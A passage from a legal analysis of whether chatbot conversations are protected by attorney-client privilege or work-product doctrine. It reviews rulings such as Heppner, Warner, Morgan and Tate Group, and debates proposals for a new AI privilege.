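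Roth and Wexler are more concerned about defendants whose public defenders have hundreds of other clients. Such a defendant might reasonably believe that nobody will research the case properly unless he does it with a chatbot. But an interpreter supplies a skill that the lawyer lacks, whereas the chatbot would make up for a lack of time. Roth and Wexler answer that a lawyer with unlimited time could learn Farsi or accounting. That is true, but accepting this argument would leave judges to decide how overworked a lawyer has to be before the client's chats become privileged.

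### Confidentiality and the terms of service

Rakoff also found that Heppner had no "reasonable expectation of confidentiality", both because Claude belongs to an outside company and because of Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025, to which users consent. Under that policy, Anthropic collected prompts and answers, used them to train Claude and reserved the right to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Anthropic could also disclose personal data in connection with disputes or litigation, and Rakoff read this as applying even without a subpoena.

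He also cited Judge Stein's statement in the copyright case that ChatGPT users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily gave to OpenAI. That statement gives him little support, because Stein was deciding whether opposing lawyers could see de-identified logs under a protective order. No user in that dispute was trying to stop a prosecutor from seeing a conversation about their own lawyer's advice.

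The privacy policy is a stronger reason to find that a chat wasn't confidential, but the same argument could apply to hosted email and documents. The companies that host them also reserve the right to disclose what their customers store, at least when they receive a valid legal demand, and lawyers and clients exchange privileged material through them every day. If any right to disclose destroyed confidentiality, most of that correspondence would lose its protection.

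Roth and Wexler would ask instead whether the client took reasonable steps to keep the exchange confidential. Most state ethics opinions already apply a similar standard to lawyers who use cloud services. They argue that the law does not require clients to study the fine print of an online service. The law also preserves the privilege for someone who confides in an impostor they reasonably believed was a lawyer.

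A chatbot still differs from an email service. An email company delivers a message to the lawyer, while a chatbot company processes the message so its own system can answer. The Stored Communications Act clearly limits when an email company may disclose the contents of messages, but it may not cover chatbots. The policy that Rakoff quoted also allowed disclosure without a court order, which gives a client less reason to expect secrecy than a policy of disclosing data only when the law compels it.

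The effect of training is harder to assess. Roth and Wexler think a trained model is unlikely to reveal incriminating details tied to a named client to another user. The law firm Cahill's note *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant’s Case Strategy Communications with Gen AI Tool* notes that the court did not consider the option to refuse training, which was available on all paid Claude accounts. The memorandum does not mention Heppner's settings. If he had refused training, he could have argued that he took a reasonable step to protect the chats, although the policy's disclosure terms would still have counted against him.

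Terms of service are best treated as evidence of how much confidentiality the user could reasonably expect. Judges should consider whether the provider may use the chats for its own purposes, whether it may disclose them voluntarily, and whether the user chose the more private settings. A judge who asked only whether the terms allowed any disclosure would find almost nothing online confidential. The New York City Bar Association similarly says that much depends on the facts and on what the parties argue. Another judge could agree with Rakoff that Claude is not a lawyer and reject a similar claim for that reason alone, without considering the privacy policy.

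### The purpose of the chats

Rakoff thought the third element was perhaps "a closer call". The defence said that Heppner had used Claude for the "express purpose of talking to counsel". Because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, Rakoff held that the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, whatever he later did with its answers. He noted that Claude disclaims giving legal advice. When prosecutors asked whether it could give such advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one.

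This is the least convincing part of the ruling. A client who writes a timeline the night before meeting his lawyer does so to get her advice, whether or not she asked for the timeline. Asking whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude also defeats his claim either way. If he did, he wanted it from a non-lawyer and fails the first element, and if he did not, he fails the third. Claude's reply to the prosecutors is weak evidence of his intentions, because people often ask chatbots for legal advice despite such warnings.

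The lawyer's direction still matters in practice, because anyone whose chats turn up in a search can say afterwards that they were notes for a lawyer. A written request from the lawyer, sent before the client opened the chatbot, is much harder to invent. Without one, a judge can look at whether the client had a meeting booked with the lawyer, whether the prompts mention it and how soon the lawyer received the result. Roth and Wexler suggest that the client's lawyer could also give a sworn statement. According to the memorandum in *Heppner*, Heppner shared the material with his lawyers, but it does not give the date, so readers cannot judge how closely the chats were tied to a consultation.

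### Sharing the chat with a lawyer, and sharing the lawyer's advice with the chatbot

Rakoff held that giving the material to the lawyers later did not make it privileged. Under a long-standing rule, a document that is not privileged in the client's hands does not become privileged when a lawyer receives it. Otherwise, a company could shield any damaging email from discovery by forwarding it to its lawyers.

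Suppose the manager still has his chat when the engineer's lawyer sends a letter. He pastes the chat into an email to the company's lawyer and asks how damaging it is. The email is probably privileged, but the original chat is not, and the engineer can still request it from his account. Privilege also doesn't protect the underlying facts, so her lawyer can ask him under oath when he decided to fire her, even if he has already told the company's lawyer.

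At the hearing, Heppner's lawyer suggested in passing that the documents contained information the lawyers had given Heppner. Rakoff responded in a footnote to the memorandum that even if some of that information had been privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by typing it into Claude, because giving information to Anthropic was no different from giving it to any other outsider.

Rakoff did not say how far that waiver went. It at least let prosecutors read the lawyers' information where it appeared in the 31 documents. A more aggressive opponent might argue that it also covered the lawyers' own emails and notes on the same subject. Rakoff did not order the lawyers to produce those, and the government's motion concerned only the exchanges with Claude.

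Roth and Wexler use the example of a diary to explain why a client's original conversation with a lawyer should stay protected even if the client's later account of it is not. A client tells his lawyer that he robbed a bank, then writes in his diary that he robbed it and told his lawyer. Police who find the diary in a lawful search can use the confession in it, but the entry does not entitle them to question the lawyer. By the same reasoning, an executive who pastes a lawyer's memo into ChatGPT for a summary creates an unprotected copy, while the memo in the lawyer's files remains privileged.

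The comparison to a private diary is imperfect, because a chatbot user sends the text to a company. Bridget McCormack and Shlomo Klapper argued in The Wall Street Journal in April that this doesn't waive privilege, since a chatbot is not a person. Roth and Wexler think such criticism misreads the ruling, which was that the chats had never been privileged. They are right about the main holding, but the footnote mentions waiver, and an opponent seeking the lawyer's memo will certainly quote it.

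### A chatbot used at a lawyer's direction

Rakoff made one remark that favours future claims. Citing *Kovel*, he wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it "might arguably be said" to have functioned like a highly trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent. He did not decide the point because everyone agreed that the lawyers had given no such direction.

Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* bases practical advice on this remark. It calls *Kovel* possibly the best tool for protecting AI work that a lawyer directs, but warns that the direction must be "genuine, documented, and meaningful" and that labels added afterwards will not help.

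A lawyer's instruction to use a chatbot may not be enough, though. It helps to prove the client's purpose, but it doesn't change the privacy policy. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use the same Claude account, Anthropic would still have had the right to disclose what he typed. An accountant who works for a law firm does not normally reserve such a right. *Kovel* also requires that the helper be necessary, or at least highly useful, for the consultation, and a lawyer might direct a client to use a chatbot that is merely convenient. If Roth and Wexler are right, some clients could qualify for the privilege without a lawyer's direction.

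### Rulings since *Heppner*

In *United States v. Kim*, the next dispute in the same courthouse, prosecutors sought the defendant's ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI. His lawyers objected on June 15, 2026 that the results would reveal "the substance of privileged communications" with them, as Inner City Press (2026) reported. Judge Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she had considered the objection.

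She rejected it a week later. Roth and Wexler cite her order for the point that privilege does not prevent the government from carrying out a valid warrant. The privilege can still limit what prosecutors read afterwards. A court may appoint an outsider to sort the seized material, or the government may use a separate team of its own lawyers. The order in *Kim* is therefore not a second ruling that chats with a chatbot fall outside the privilege. But it means a defendant may have to claim the privilege after OpenAI has sent the chats, and must first find out about the warrant.

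In late November 2026, a tracker kept by the law firm Crowell (2026) listed four rulings on AI and legal protections, of which only *Heppner* dealt with attorney-client privilege. The latest, *Fontainebleau Florida Hotel v. Boteach*, decided by a federal court in Florida in October, concerned work product. The tracker omits the Texas and New York state rulings from June that *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes as a break with *Heppner*. Those rulings protected work product, so they conflict with Rakoff's decision on that point but not on attorney-client privilege. The tracker may also have missed rulings on attorney-client privilege, particularly from state trial courts.

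### Four ways of using a chatbot

The table applies the three elements to four common situations. A court has ruled on attorney-client privilege only in the first, and that ruling does not bind other judges.

| Situation | Lawyer and client | Confidentiality | Purpose | Ruled on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account, client acting alone | Missing, according to *Heppner* | Weak if the provider may train on chats or disclose them voluntarily | Disputed if the client is preparing to see a lawyer | Yes, in *Heppner*: not privileged |
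| Business account, employee acting alone | Still missing, unless *Kovel* covers helpers the client chooses | Stronger, depending on the contract | Often a business decision, not legal advice | No |
| Business account, at a lawyer's direction | Arguable under *Kovel* | Stronger, depending on the contract | Easier to prove | No, only the remark in *Heppner* |
| Lawyer's own use for a client | Strong, by analogy with legal research | Depends on the tool and the lawyer's precautions | Usually clear | No |

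If the engineer used a free ChatGPT account to organise her recollections before first meeting a lawyer, she would probably lose a claim of attorney-client privilege before a judge who followed *Heppner*. Under Roth and Wexler's test, she could try to show that she needed ChatGPT's help to explain a complicated safety fault. If the manager used a similar account to ask how to dismiss her without trouble, he would lose under either approach, because he was not preparing to consult a lawyer.

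His claim would be only slightly stronger if he had used his work account. Squire Patton Boggs' *Recent Federal Court Decision Highlights Privilege Risks of Consumer AI Use* (2026) notes that *Heppner* was limited to its facts and did not address enterprise tools. A contract that forbids training and restricts disclosure would answer many of Rakoff's points about confidentiality, but it would not make the chatbot a lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the ruling's reasoning extends to some enterprise services on which non-lawyers can ask legal questions. That seems correct, so companies that buy a business account mainly to secure privilege may still lack it.

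The company has a stronger claim to privilege when its lawyer directs the use of the chatbot. Suppose that after receiving the engineer's letter, the lawyer asks the manager in writing to use the company's chatbot to prepare a chronology for her, and to send it to nobody else. In *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects courts to distinguish enterprise tools used at counsel's direction from consumer tools. The engineer could still object that the chatbot was a convenience, because the manager could have written the chronology himself. The company would have a better argument if the lawyer had asked him to use the chatbot to translate several hundred emails from a Korean supplier, because that is close to what the interpreter does in *Kovel*. Neither instruction would protect the conversation he had in February.

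A lawyer's own prompts have the strongest claim to privilege. Federal courts have held that research a lawyer does to answer a client's request is privileged. Roth and Wexler observe that a lawyer who searches Westlaw, a legal database, may also reveal something about the client to the company that owns it. A prompt usually reveals far more than a search, so the choice of tool matters. Only the client can waive the privilege, and a lawyer's unauthorised disclosure generally does not waive it. But if the client agreed to the use of a consumer chatbot, an opponent could cite *Heppner* to argue that nobody expected the prompts to stay confidential.

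Lawyers who break professional rules when using a chatbot may face discipline even if the chat remains privileged. California's bar warned in 2023 that lawyers must not enter a client's confidential information into an AI tool without adequate protections, according to JD Supra's *Client Use of AI Creates Possibly Discoverable Information*. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, covers confidentiality and informed consent. The law firm Jones Walker notes that neither Opinion 512 nor any reported decision deals with a lawyer who creates a public link to a chatbot conversation. Such a lawyer would struggle to argue that they took reasonable precautions, since anyone with the link could read what the client had said.

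## Claiming work-product protection for a chat

A chat that fails the test for attorney-client privilege may still qualify as work product, because the federal civil rule covers preparation for a lawsuit by the parties themselves. The engineer was doing such preparation when she outlined her claim with ChatGPT. Courts have so far sided with litigants who, like her, had no lawyer. They disagree about people who have a lawyer but consult a chatbot on their own initiative. The wording of the civil rule favours those people too, but a judge who follows *Heppner* would make them hand over their chats.

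### What the rule protects

Rule 26(b)(3)(A) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure ordinarily prevents a party from obtaining documents prepared in anticipation of litigation "by or for another party or its representative". The representative may be a lawyer, consultant, insurer or agent. The rule grew out of *Hickman v. Taylor*, a 1947 Supreme Court decision about a lawyer's notes on witnesses. Some courts later protected only material prepared by a lawyer. According to *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, the drafters amended the rule in 1970 specifically to include material prepared by or for a party.

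The party must have prepared the document because of a lawsuit, actual or expected, and not in the ordinary course of business. The manager's chat of February 28 would probably fail this test, because he was deciding how to dismiss someone. The company could argue that he was worried about a claim. But if it expected litigation that day, it probably also had a duty to preserve evidence, and he deleted the chat on March 10. The company would struggle to persuade a judge that he was preparing for a lawsuit during the chat but had no reason to expect one when he deleted it.

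Lawyers divide work product into two kinds. Ordinary work product is mostly factual, such as a timeline, and an opponent can obtain it by showing substantial need and undue hardship. Opinion work product consists of mental impressions, conclusions and legal theories, and courts rarely order anyone to produce it. A single chat can contain both. Suppose a colleague told the engineer what he had overheard, and she typed his account into ChatGPT and asked whether it would help her case. If he has since died, the company can no longer get his account from him, so it might persuade a judge to release that part of the chat with her question removed. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) predicts that opposing parties will increasingly argue about which kind of work product a chat is.

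Work-product protection is harder to waive than attorney-client privilege because it is meant to stop one side from exploiting the other's preparation, not to keep a secret between two people. A party usually waives it only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way that makes an adversary substantially more likely to get it. The engineer could show her timeline to a friend without losing protection, unless the friend was likely to pass it to the company.

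### Lawyers' own prompts

An early ruling on chatbot prompts, *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), concerned prompts written by lawyers. The novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors had sued OpenAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California, alleging that it trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. Their complaint included summaries of the books that ChatGPT had produced. OpenAI asked for the prompts and account settings behind those summaries and for the lawyers' other tests, including any that had produced nothing useful. A magistrate judge ordered the authors to hand over all of it. He considered the prompts ordinary work product and thought the authors had waived protection by relying on some of the results.

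In August 2024 District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed most of that order. She held that the prompts were opinion work product because they showed how the lawyers had decided to question ChatGPT. The plaintiffs had to produce the prompts and settings behind the examples in their complaint, but could withhold the rest. OpenAI therefore could not tell from the lawyers' records how many attempts a summary had taken, but it could run its own tests on ChatGPT.

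The same court took a similar view in December 2025 in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*. Cox (2026) reports in *Your AI Prompts Aren’t Thinking* that the court treated the prompts and settings used in an investigation as opinion work product.

An expert witness's prompts are much easier to obtain, because the other side is entitled to test the expert's methods. According to Spencer Fane, the magistrate judge in the Connecticut case *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* held that an expert's prompts were part of the expert's methodology and not protected notes or drafts. A district judge, apparently in the same case, has since agreed that prompts used to choose an expert's documents form part of the basis for the expert's opinions. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) adds that nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts.

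### Litigants without a lawyer

In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026), Gilbarco demanded everything about former employee Sohyon Warner's use of AI in her discrimination lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused the demand on February 10, first because Gilbarco had filed its motion 18 days after discovery closed. He held in the alternative that Rule 26(b)(3)(A) protected the material as work product and that the request was irrelevant or at least disproportionate. The late filing would have been enough to decide the motion, so his discussion of work product carries less weight than later citations suggest.

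Gilbarco argued that Warner had waived protection by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that AI programs are "tools, not persons", even though people at the provider may be administering them. He did not need that distinction, because under the waiver standard he applied, Warner could have shown the same text to a person without losing protection, as long as that person was unlikely to give it to Gilbarco.

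Patti also accepted Warner's argument that the company wanted her thought process "rather than any existing document". That argument is hard to reconcile with a chat log, which is an existing document if she kept it. A simpler reason to protect the log is that she prepared it for her lawsuit. In the same order, Patti refused to give Warner two internal investigation reports that Gilbarco had withheld. He wrote that each side was trying to obtain the other's thought processes while protecting its own, and that he would not order either side to produce them.

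Archie Morgan, a manager suing V2X for discrimination and retaliation, also had no lawyer. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell explained more fully why Rule 26(b)(3) could cover his use of AI. She found nothing in the rule's text that required a lawyer's involvement for protection. Courts had already protected the diaries and notebooks of people who represented themselves, and an opponent could not have demanded a lawyer's equivalent notes. She thought these protections mattered even more now that AI might let ordinary people act as their own advocates.

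Braswell rejected the idea that storing a chat with a provider automatically waives protection. She compared chatbots to email services, which also hold their users' messages, and observed that chatbots encourage people to disclose sensitive information. She reasoned that an adversary was "highly unlikely" to obtain the chats without some legal process. The possibility that an opponent could use that process to request them does not itself waive protection, because any document can be requested that way and none would then be protected.

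V2X had asked for the name of Morgan's AI tool and new restrictions on using such tools with confidential documents, but not for his chats. Braswell ordered him to name any tool he had used with those documents, because he had not explained how the name would reveal his strategy. Her reasoning about the contents of chats is persuasive, but she did not have to decide whether any particular conversation qualified for protection.

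She also noted that the rule's extra protection for opinion work product covers a party's lawyer or other representative. A party's own impressions receive the general protection. Patti quoted Warner's claim to the "heightened protection" for opinions without discussing this limit. Someone who represents herself could argue that she is both party and representative, but neither order settles whether her legal theories get the same protection as a lawyer's.

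Fischer relied on *Morgan* when she blocked the subpoena to OpenAI for Recchio's chats in *Assini v Hayward*. New York's rule is stricter than the federal rule in one respect, because it protects only material prepared "solely in anticipation of litigation". The subpoena covered any chat that mentioned the company, so it might have included ordinary business conversations as well as Recchio's legal preparation. Fischer quashed the entire subpoena without examining the chats. She also warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation and that he could face sanctions if he broke the court's rules on it.

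### *Heppner* and the role of counsel

Rakoff ruled against Heppner, the executive who had prepared defence reports with Claude, on the same day that Patti ruled for Warner. He explained his ruling in writing a week later and did not mention *Warner*. He was willing to assume that Heppner had prepared the reports in anticipation of litigation, but still denied them work-product protection.

Rakoff relied on decisions of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. That court describes work product as material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel" and emphasises the lawyer's mental processes. A client's papers may qualify if disclosing them would reveal the lawyer's thinking. Heppner's lawyers had not directed the work, and they accepted that the documents did not reflect their strategy when he wrote them, although they affected it later.

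Heppner cited *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a civil case in which a magistrate judge in the same court protected a plaintiff's communications with a man who was then her lawyer and later her husband. The magistrate judge held that it did not matter whether he was acting as her lawyer at the time or whether another lawyer had directed the work. Rakoff disagreed, reasoning that this holding undermined the purpose of work-product protection, which is to give lawyers a private space to prepare.

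Heppner also relied on Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16(b)(2)(A), which lets a defendant withhold documents he made during the investigation or defence when prosecutors request them in discovery. Rakoff held that the rule did not apply because agents had seized the documents under a search warrant. Heppner might have been able to withhold the same documents if the agents had not found them and prosecutors had requested them later.

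McGuireWoods, in *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026), found the denial of work-product protection surprising. The denial is easier to defend in a criminal case, where the civil rule's reference to a "party" does not apply, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out. But Rakoff did not limit his reasoning to criminal cases. He rejected the holding of a civil case and cited both civil and grand jury precedents. An opponent in a civil lawsuit in Manhattan could therefore cite *Heppner*, although another judge there could prefer *Shih*, since neither decision is binding.

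In *Heppner*, Rakoff found that the documents had never been work product, and his remark about waiver concerned privileged information that the lawyers had given Heppner. Foley & Lardner is therefore wrong to describe the case as holding that sharing information with AI waives work-product protection.

### Acting alone despite having a lawyer

Kris Tate's position was closer to Heppner's than to Warner's. Martínez (2026) reports in *Texas Judge Shields Some ChatGPT Chats As Work Product* that Tate's company, Tate Group Automotive, had lawyers in a dispute over the buyout of a car dealership. Tate, who is not a lawyer, discussed the case with ChatGPT without the lawyers' direction. The defendants, including Legacy Automotive Capital, asked the Texas Business Court to order production of the chats.

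Judge Grant Dorfman read the chats privately, then on June 3, 2026 ordered the company to produce a handful of pages from one document and let it withhold the rest, according to *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (Kelly, Pencook and colleagues, 2026). Texas Rule 192.5 covers documents prepared and mental impressions developed "by or for a party" in anticipation of a lawsuit. Dorfman found that the rule's wording plainly covered most of Tate's conversations. He followed *Warner* and *Morgan* on waiver and rejected the defendants' reliance on *Heppner*.

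Private review allowed Dorfman to separate protected from unprotected pages without showing either to the defendants. Fischer could have asked to see Recchio's chats for the same reason. But the method takes a judge's time and would be impractical if someone had consulted a chatbot every day for two years.

ACEDS attributes Tate's success to the word "party" in the Texas rule and calls that language an outlier, but the federal rule uses the same word. Schwegmann and Barnes (2026) argue more convincingly in *What the Feds Took, Texas May Protect* that the main difference is how courts have read the two rules. They also warn that Dorfman's decision is a minute entry, a provisional ruling that either side could ask him to reconsider through a formal motion.

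Less than two weeks later, a Massachusetts judge reached the opposite result in another business dispute, over whether Earl Wade Shealy Jr. had defaulted on a $2 million promissory note. Shealy emailed the loan documents and a default letter to his girlfriend, who entered them into ChatGPT and sent him a draft reply and other documents. His lawyer was not involved.

Judge Debra Squires-Lee ordered production of the emails and the ChatGPT documents. New England Biz Law Update's *Work product privilege doesn’t protect AI docs created by girlfriend* (2026) quotes her conclusion that neither a romantic partner's queries nor the answers are work product "unless performed at the direction of counsel". She distinguished *Morgan* because Shealy had sophisticated lawyers. Kurt Fliegauf, a litigator quoted in the same article, said that people without lawyers, unlike those who have them, may need AI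 to develop their legal theories.

That is a sensible reason to care about litigants like Morgan, but the federal rule does not require a party to need the document. It also covers documents that someone else prepares for a party, which seems to describe what Shealy's girlfriend did. Day Pitney's *Work product privilege doesn't protect AI docs created by girlfriend* (2026) summarises comments to Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly by Jonathan Handler, a partner at the firm. He thought the case depended on traditional work-product principles and the new question of whether a romantic partner could be a party's representative. If he was right, Shealy might have been able to withhold the documents had he typed the prompts himself. But Squires-Lee relied on *Heppner*, in which the defendant had typed the prompts himself and lost.

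In *Fontainebleau Florida Hotel v. Boteach*, the latest federal ruling in Crowell's tracker, the Southern District of Florida held on October 21, 2026 that Rule 26(b)(3) can protect AI materials that a party prepared without direction from counsel. But the court refused to let the defendant withhold all its communications with AI platforms. To protect a document, the defendant would need evidence that it had prepared that document in anticipation of litigation. This seems the best approach so far, because it applies the rule's actual test and leaves chats about ordinary business open to discovery.

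### Confidential documents in a chatbot

Most protective orders restrict disclosure to a list of permitted people, such as lawyers and experts. Uploading material covered by such an order to ChatGPT might violate the order, even though the provider is not an adversary and the upload does not waive work-product protection.

In *Morgan*, both sides agreed to add a clause about AI but proposed different wording. Morgan wanted to allow tools in a "secure, closed-circuit environment". Braswell thought this addressed unauthorised access more than what providers themselves might do with the data. She wrote her own clause, which bars anyone from putting confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract:

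- forbids it to store or use the information to train or improve its model;
- forbids disclosure to third parties, except where the service cannot work without it and they accept equivalent obligations;
- lets the user have the information deleted on request.

Anyone who relies on this exception must keep written proof of the contract terms. Braswell acknowledged that the clause would rule out most free and cheap AI tools, which put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. Business accounts with suitable terms may be too expensive for them or available only to organisations. She therefore cautioned both sides against marking too many documents confidential. Morgan could still use a chatbot for work without confidential information, such as legal research.

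Dorfman followed part of this approach when he ordered Tate's company to identify the discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT. He left open whether any upload had breached the protective order, and advised the parties to amend the order to remove the doubt. The engineer could face the same problem if she pasted a colleague's confidential personnel file into a free account to compare their treatment. The company might not get her analysis, but it could learn that she had uploaded the file and ask for sanctions. Patti noted that Gilbarco, despite extensive questioning about Warner's use of AI, had no evidence that she had uploaded protected documents.

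### Whether the rulings conflict

Different facts explain some of the apparent conflict. *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Assini* were civil cases involving people without lawyers, while Heppner was a criminal defendant with a legal team. Braswell distinguished *Heppner* on both grounds, adding that a person who represents herself has no separate lawyer to act independently of.

These distinctions do not fully explain the rulings. Warner had lawyers earlier in her case, and Gilbarco's demand covered her use of AI throughout the lawsuit, but Patti did not treat the period before her lawyers withdrew any differently. Tate and Shealy were both in civil disputes and had lawyers but acted without their direction, yet only Tate was allowed to withhold most of the chats. Shealy's girlfriend typed the prompts for him, but Squires-Lee also required a lawyer's direction, which would have defeated Tate's claim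 too. Her reasoning therefore conflicts with Dorfman's, although the different state rules and the girlfriend's role could reconcile the results.

The engineer's chances also depend on where the court is. If she prepares her case with ChatGPT before hiring a lawyer, she has a good claim to protection in most federal civil courts. If she continues on her own after hiring one, she can cite *Fontainebleau* and the text of Rule 26(b)(3). In New York, the company would answer with the Second Circuit precedents that Rakoff used, and she would have to persuade the judge that they do not narrow the civil rule. All the rulings in the table come from trial courts, so none settles the question nationally.

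| Ruling | User | Tool | Protection claimed | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tremblay*, Northern District of California, August 2024 | Authors' lawyers | ChatGPT | Work product | Protected, except for prompts and settings behind examples in the complaint | The prompts revealed the lawyers' thinking |
| *Warner*, Eastern District of Michigan, February 10, 2026 | Plaintiff without a lawyer | ChatGPT | Attorney-client privilege and work product | Protected as work product | She was preparing her own case and had not disclosed the material to an adversary; the motion was also late |
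| *Heppner*, Southern District of New York, February 10, 2026 | Criminal defendant with lawyers, acting alone | Consumer version of Claude | Attorney-client privilege and work product | Not protected | For work product, counsel had not directed the work and it did not reflect their strategy |
| *Morgan*, District of Colorado, March 30, 2026 | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Not named in the order | Work product, including the tool's name | Protection available for AI use, but not for the tool's name | The civil rule covers a party's own preparation |
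| *Tate Group*, Texas Business Court, June 3, 2026 | Company principal with lawyers, acting alone | ChatGPT | Work product | Mostly protected; company must list discovery material it shared | The Texas rule covers material prepared by or for a party |
| *Assini*, New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, June 4, 2026 | Defendant without a lawyer | ChatGPT | New York's protection for litigation preparation | Subpoena to OpenAI quashed | The judge found *Morgan* persuasive |
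| *Shealy*, Massachusetts Superior Court, June 16, 2026 | Girlfriend of a plaintiff with lawyers | ChatGPT | Work product | Not protected | Counsel had not directed the work |
| *Fontainebleau*, Southern District of Florida, October 21, 2026 | A defendant | AI platforms | Work product for all AI communications | Blanket claim rejected; claims for specific documents allowed | Protection depends on why the party prepared each document |

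## Proposals for an AI privilege, and the law outside the United States

Judges have so far decided these claims with rules made for lawyers, accountants and notebooks. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a new rule. He wrote on X on June 5, 2025 that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor" and that his company had been thinking about "something like 'AI privilege'". The arguments for such a privilege better support narrower measures, such as protection for people who cannot get a professional's help, together with limits on what providers do with chats.

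Altman was also defending his company in a lawsuit. VentureBeat (2025) reported that OpenAI first told users about Judge Wang's preservation order on the day of his post. A privilege would have given OpenAI another reason to resist the order. It could also be good for business. The law professor Jonah Perlin pointed out in Bloomberg Law's *No, Generative AI Didn't Just Kill the Attorney-Client Privilege* that users might share more confidential information if lawmakers protected it. Altman may still be right, but OpenAI's interests are a reason to ask whether the user or the company would control the privilege.

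### The case for a privilege

The argument for an AI privilege begins with how people already use chatbots, and hardly anyone disputes those uses. *Protecting Self-Represented Litigants Who Use ChatGPT for Legal Advice* (2026), an article in the Duke Law & Technology Review, describes how the public is turning to AI for legal help and argues that existing confidentiality doctrines are inadequate. Many people also use chatbots for company or comfort. Sievers (2026), in *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace*, cites a 2025 survey in which 42% of high school students had used AI for companionship or knew someone who had. Even Robbins, in the November 2025 essay *Against an AI Privilege*, accepts that some people tell chatbots about trauma or suicidal thoughts because therapy is too expensive or stigmatized.

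The next premise is that people will not be candid without confidentiality. Alexander Kolodin, a lawyer and Republican member of the Arizona House, told a committee that people need "a full and frank conversation" to get good medical or legal advice. He said they have to mention things they did wrong, including things they did not know were wrong.

There is little evidence for this premise. When the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), it could cite near-uniform state law and a clinical consensus that treatment depends on confidentiality. Robbins finds no comparable record for chatbots and notes that people already confide in services that have no privilege. But many of those people probably assume that nobody will read their chats, and they may become more guarded as they hear about cases like R.K.C.'s.

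How much evidence a privilege would keep from courts depends on whether users would confide in chatbots without one. Roth and Wexler describe a theory that attorney-client privilege deprives courts of very little evidence, because clients would not have made the damaging statements without it. Chatbot users already make such statements without a privilege, so adopting one today would exclude existing evidence in return for an uncertain gain in candour. If users stopped confiding, a privilege would deprive courts of less evidence and do more to encourage candour.

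The premise about money is more persuasive. A manager can ask the company's lawyer in private what the engineer has to ask ChatGPT. Roth and Wexler report that public defenders in San Francisco were so overburdened that they risked jail for contempt rather than take more cases. In civil cases, Americans have no general constitutional right to a lawyer, even if they could go to jail.

That argument supports helping people without lawyers, but a general privilege would also help executives who have in-house lawyers. Work-product protection already covers many unrepresented litigants once they expect a lawsuit. It leaves unprotected the earlier conversations in which people try to find out whether they have a legal problem, and almost everything people say about their health.

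Roth and Wexler would start with the existing privileges. If those prove inadequate, they note, any federal district judge could recognise an AI privilege after finding that it serves interests important enough to outweigh the loss of evidence.

### Robbins's objections

Robbins thinks judges should refuse to recognise an AI privilege. He argues that recognised privileges have four things in common: a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty of secrecy on the person who hears the confidence, a protected purpose, and a public benefit large enough to justify losing evidence. A chatbot has no licence that it could lose for breaking a confidence, and its provider can rewrite the privacy policy. He also points out that nobody proposes a privilege for calculators, even though they can do an accountant's sums.

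He also compares chats to diaries, which courts can order people to produce no matter how intimate they are. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* makes the same point about conversations with friends, and adds that even a contractual promise of confidentiality may not create a privilege. The comparison with a diary is incomplete because a diary does not answer, so someone can stop keeping one without losing access to advice.

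Existing privileges do protect human relationships, but that does not mean legislators must limit privilege to them. Robbins counts marriage among the protected relationships, although no licensing board oversees spouses either. A statute could also create the duty he finds missing, for example by protecting chats only if the provider accepted penalties for disclosing them or using them for its own purposes. A judge deciding one motion could not set up such a scheme, so this part of his argument is much stronger against courts creating a privilege than against legislatures doing so.

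Robbins's point about lost evidence is harder to answer. People move from a legal question to a business plan to a complaint about a colleague within one conversation, and judges would have to decide which parts were privileged. Companies could run damaging material through a chatbot and claim that it was privileged. An exception for crime or fraud, which attorney-client privilege already has, would catch some abuses but also produce more of the preliminary disputes that Robbins fears.

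He would rather have legislatures require providers to keep chats only briefly by default, get consent before training on sensitive chats, undergo independent audits, and disclose chats only under a judge's supervision. He is open to legislatures trying narrow protections for therapeutic uses.

### Arizona's one-sentence bill

Kolodin's proposal, *House Bill 2410* (Arizona House of Representatives, 2026), went much further. In a single sentence, it would have made a communication with an AI privileged if the person "would have been entitled to privileged communication" when seeking the same advice from a human professional. Its five sponsors included a Democrat, and a House committee approved it 6 to 0 on February 12. The bill crossed to the Senate later that month, and a committee there held it without a vote on March 11. BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead from June 14.

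The bill would have helped many people who cannot afford a lawyer. But a law like this might also protect the manager's chat about dismissing the engineer, because the same conversation with a lawyer would probably have been privileged. Krafton's chief executive could have made a similar claim for his questions about cancelling the earnout. Opponents would argue that both men wanted business advice, and judges would have to decide what kind of professional each chatbot had replaced.

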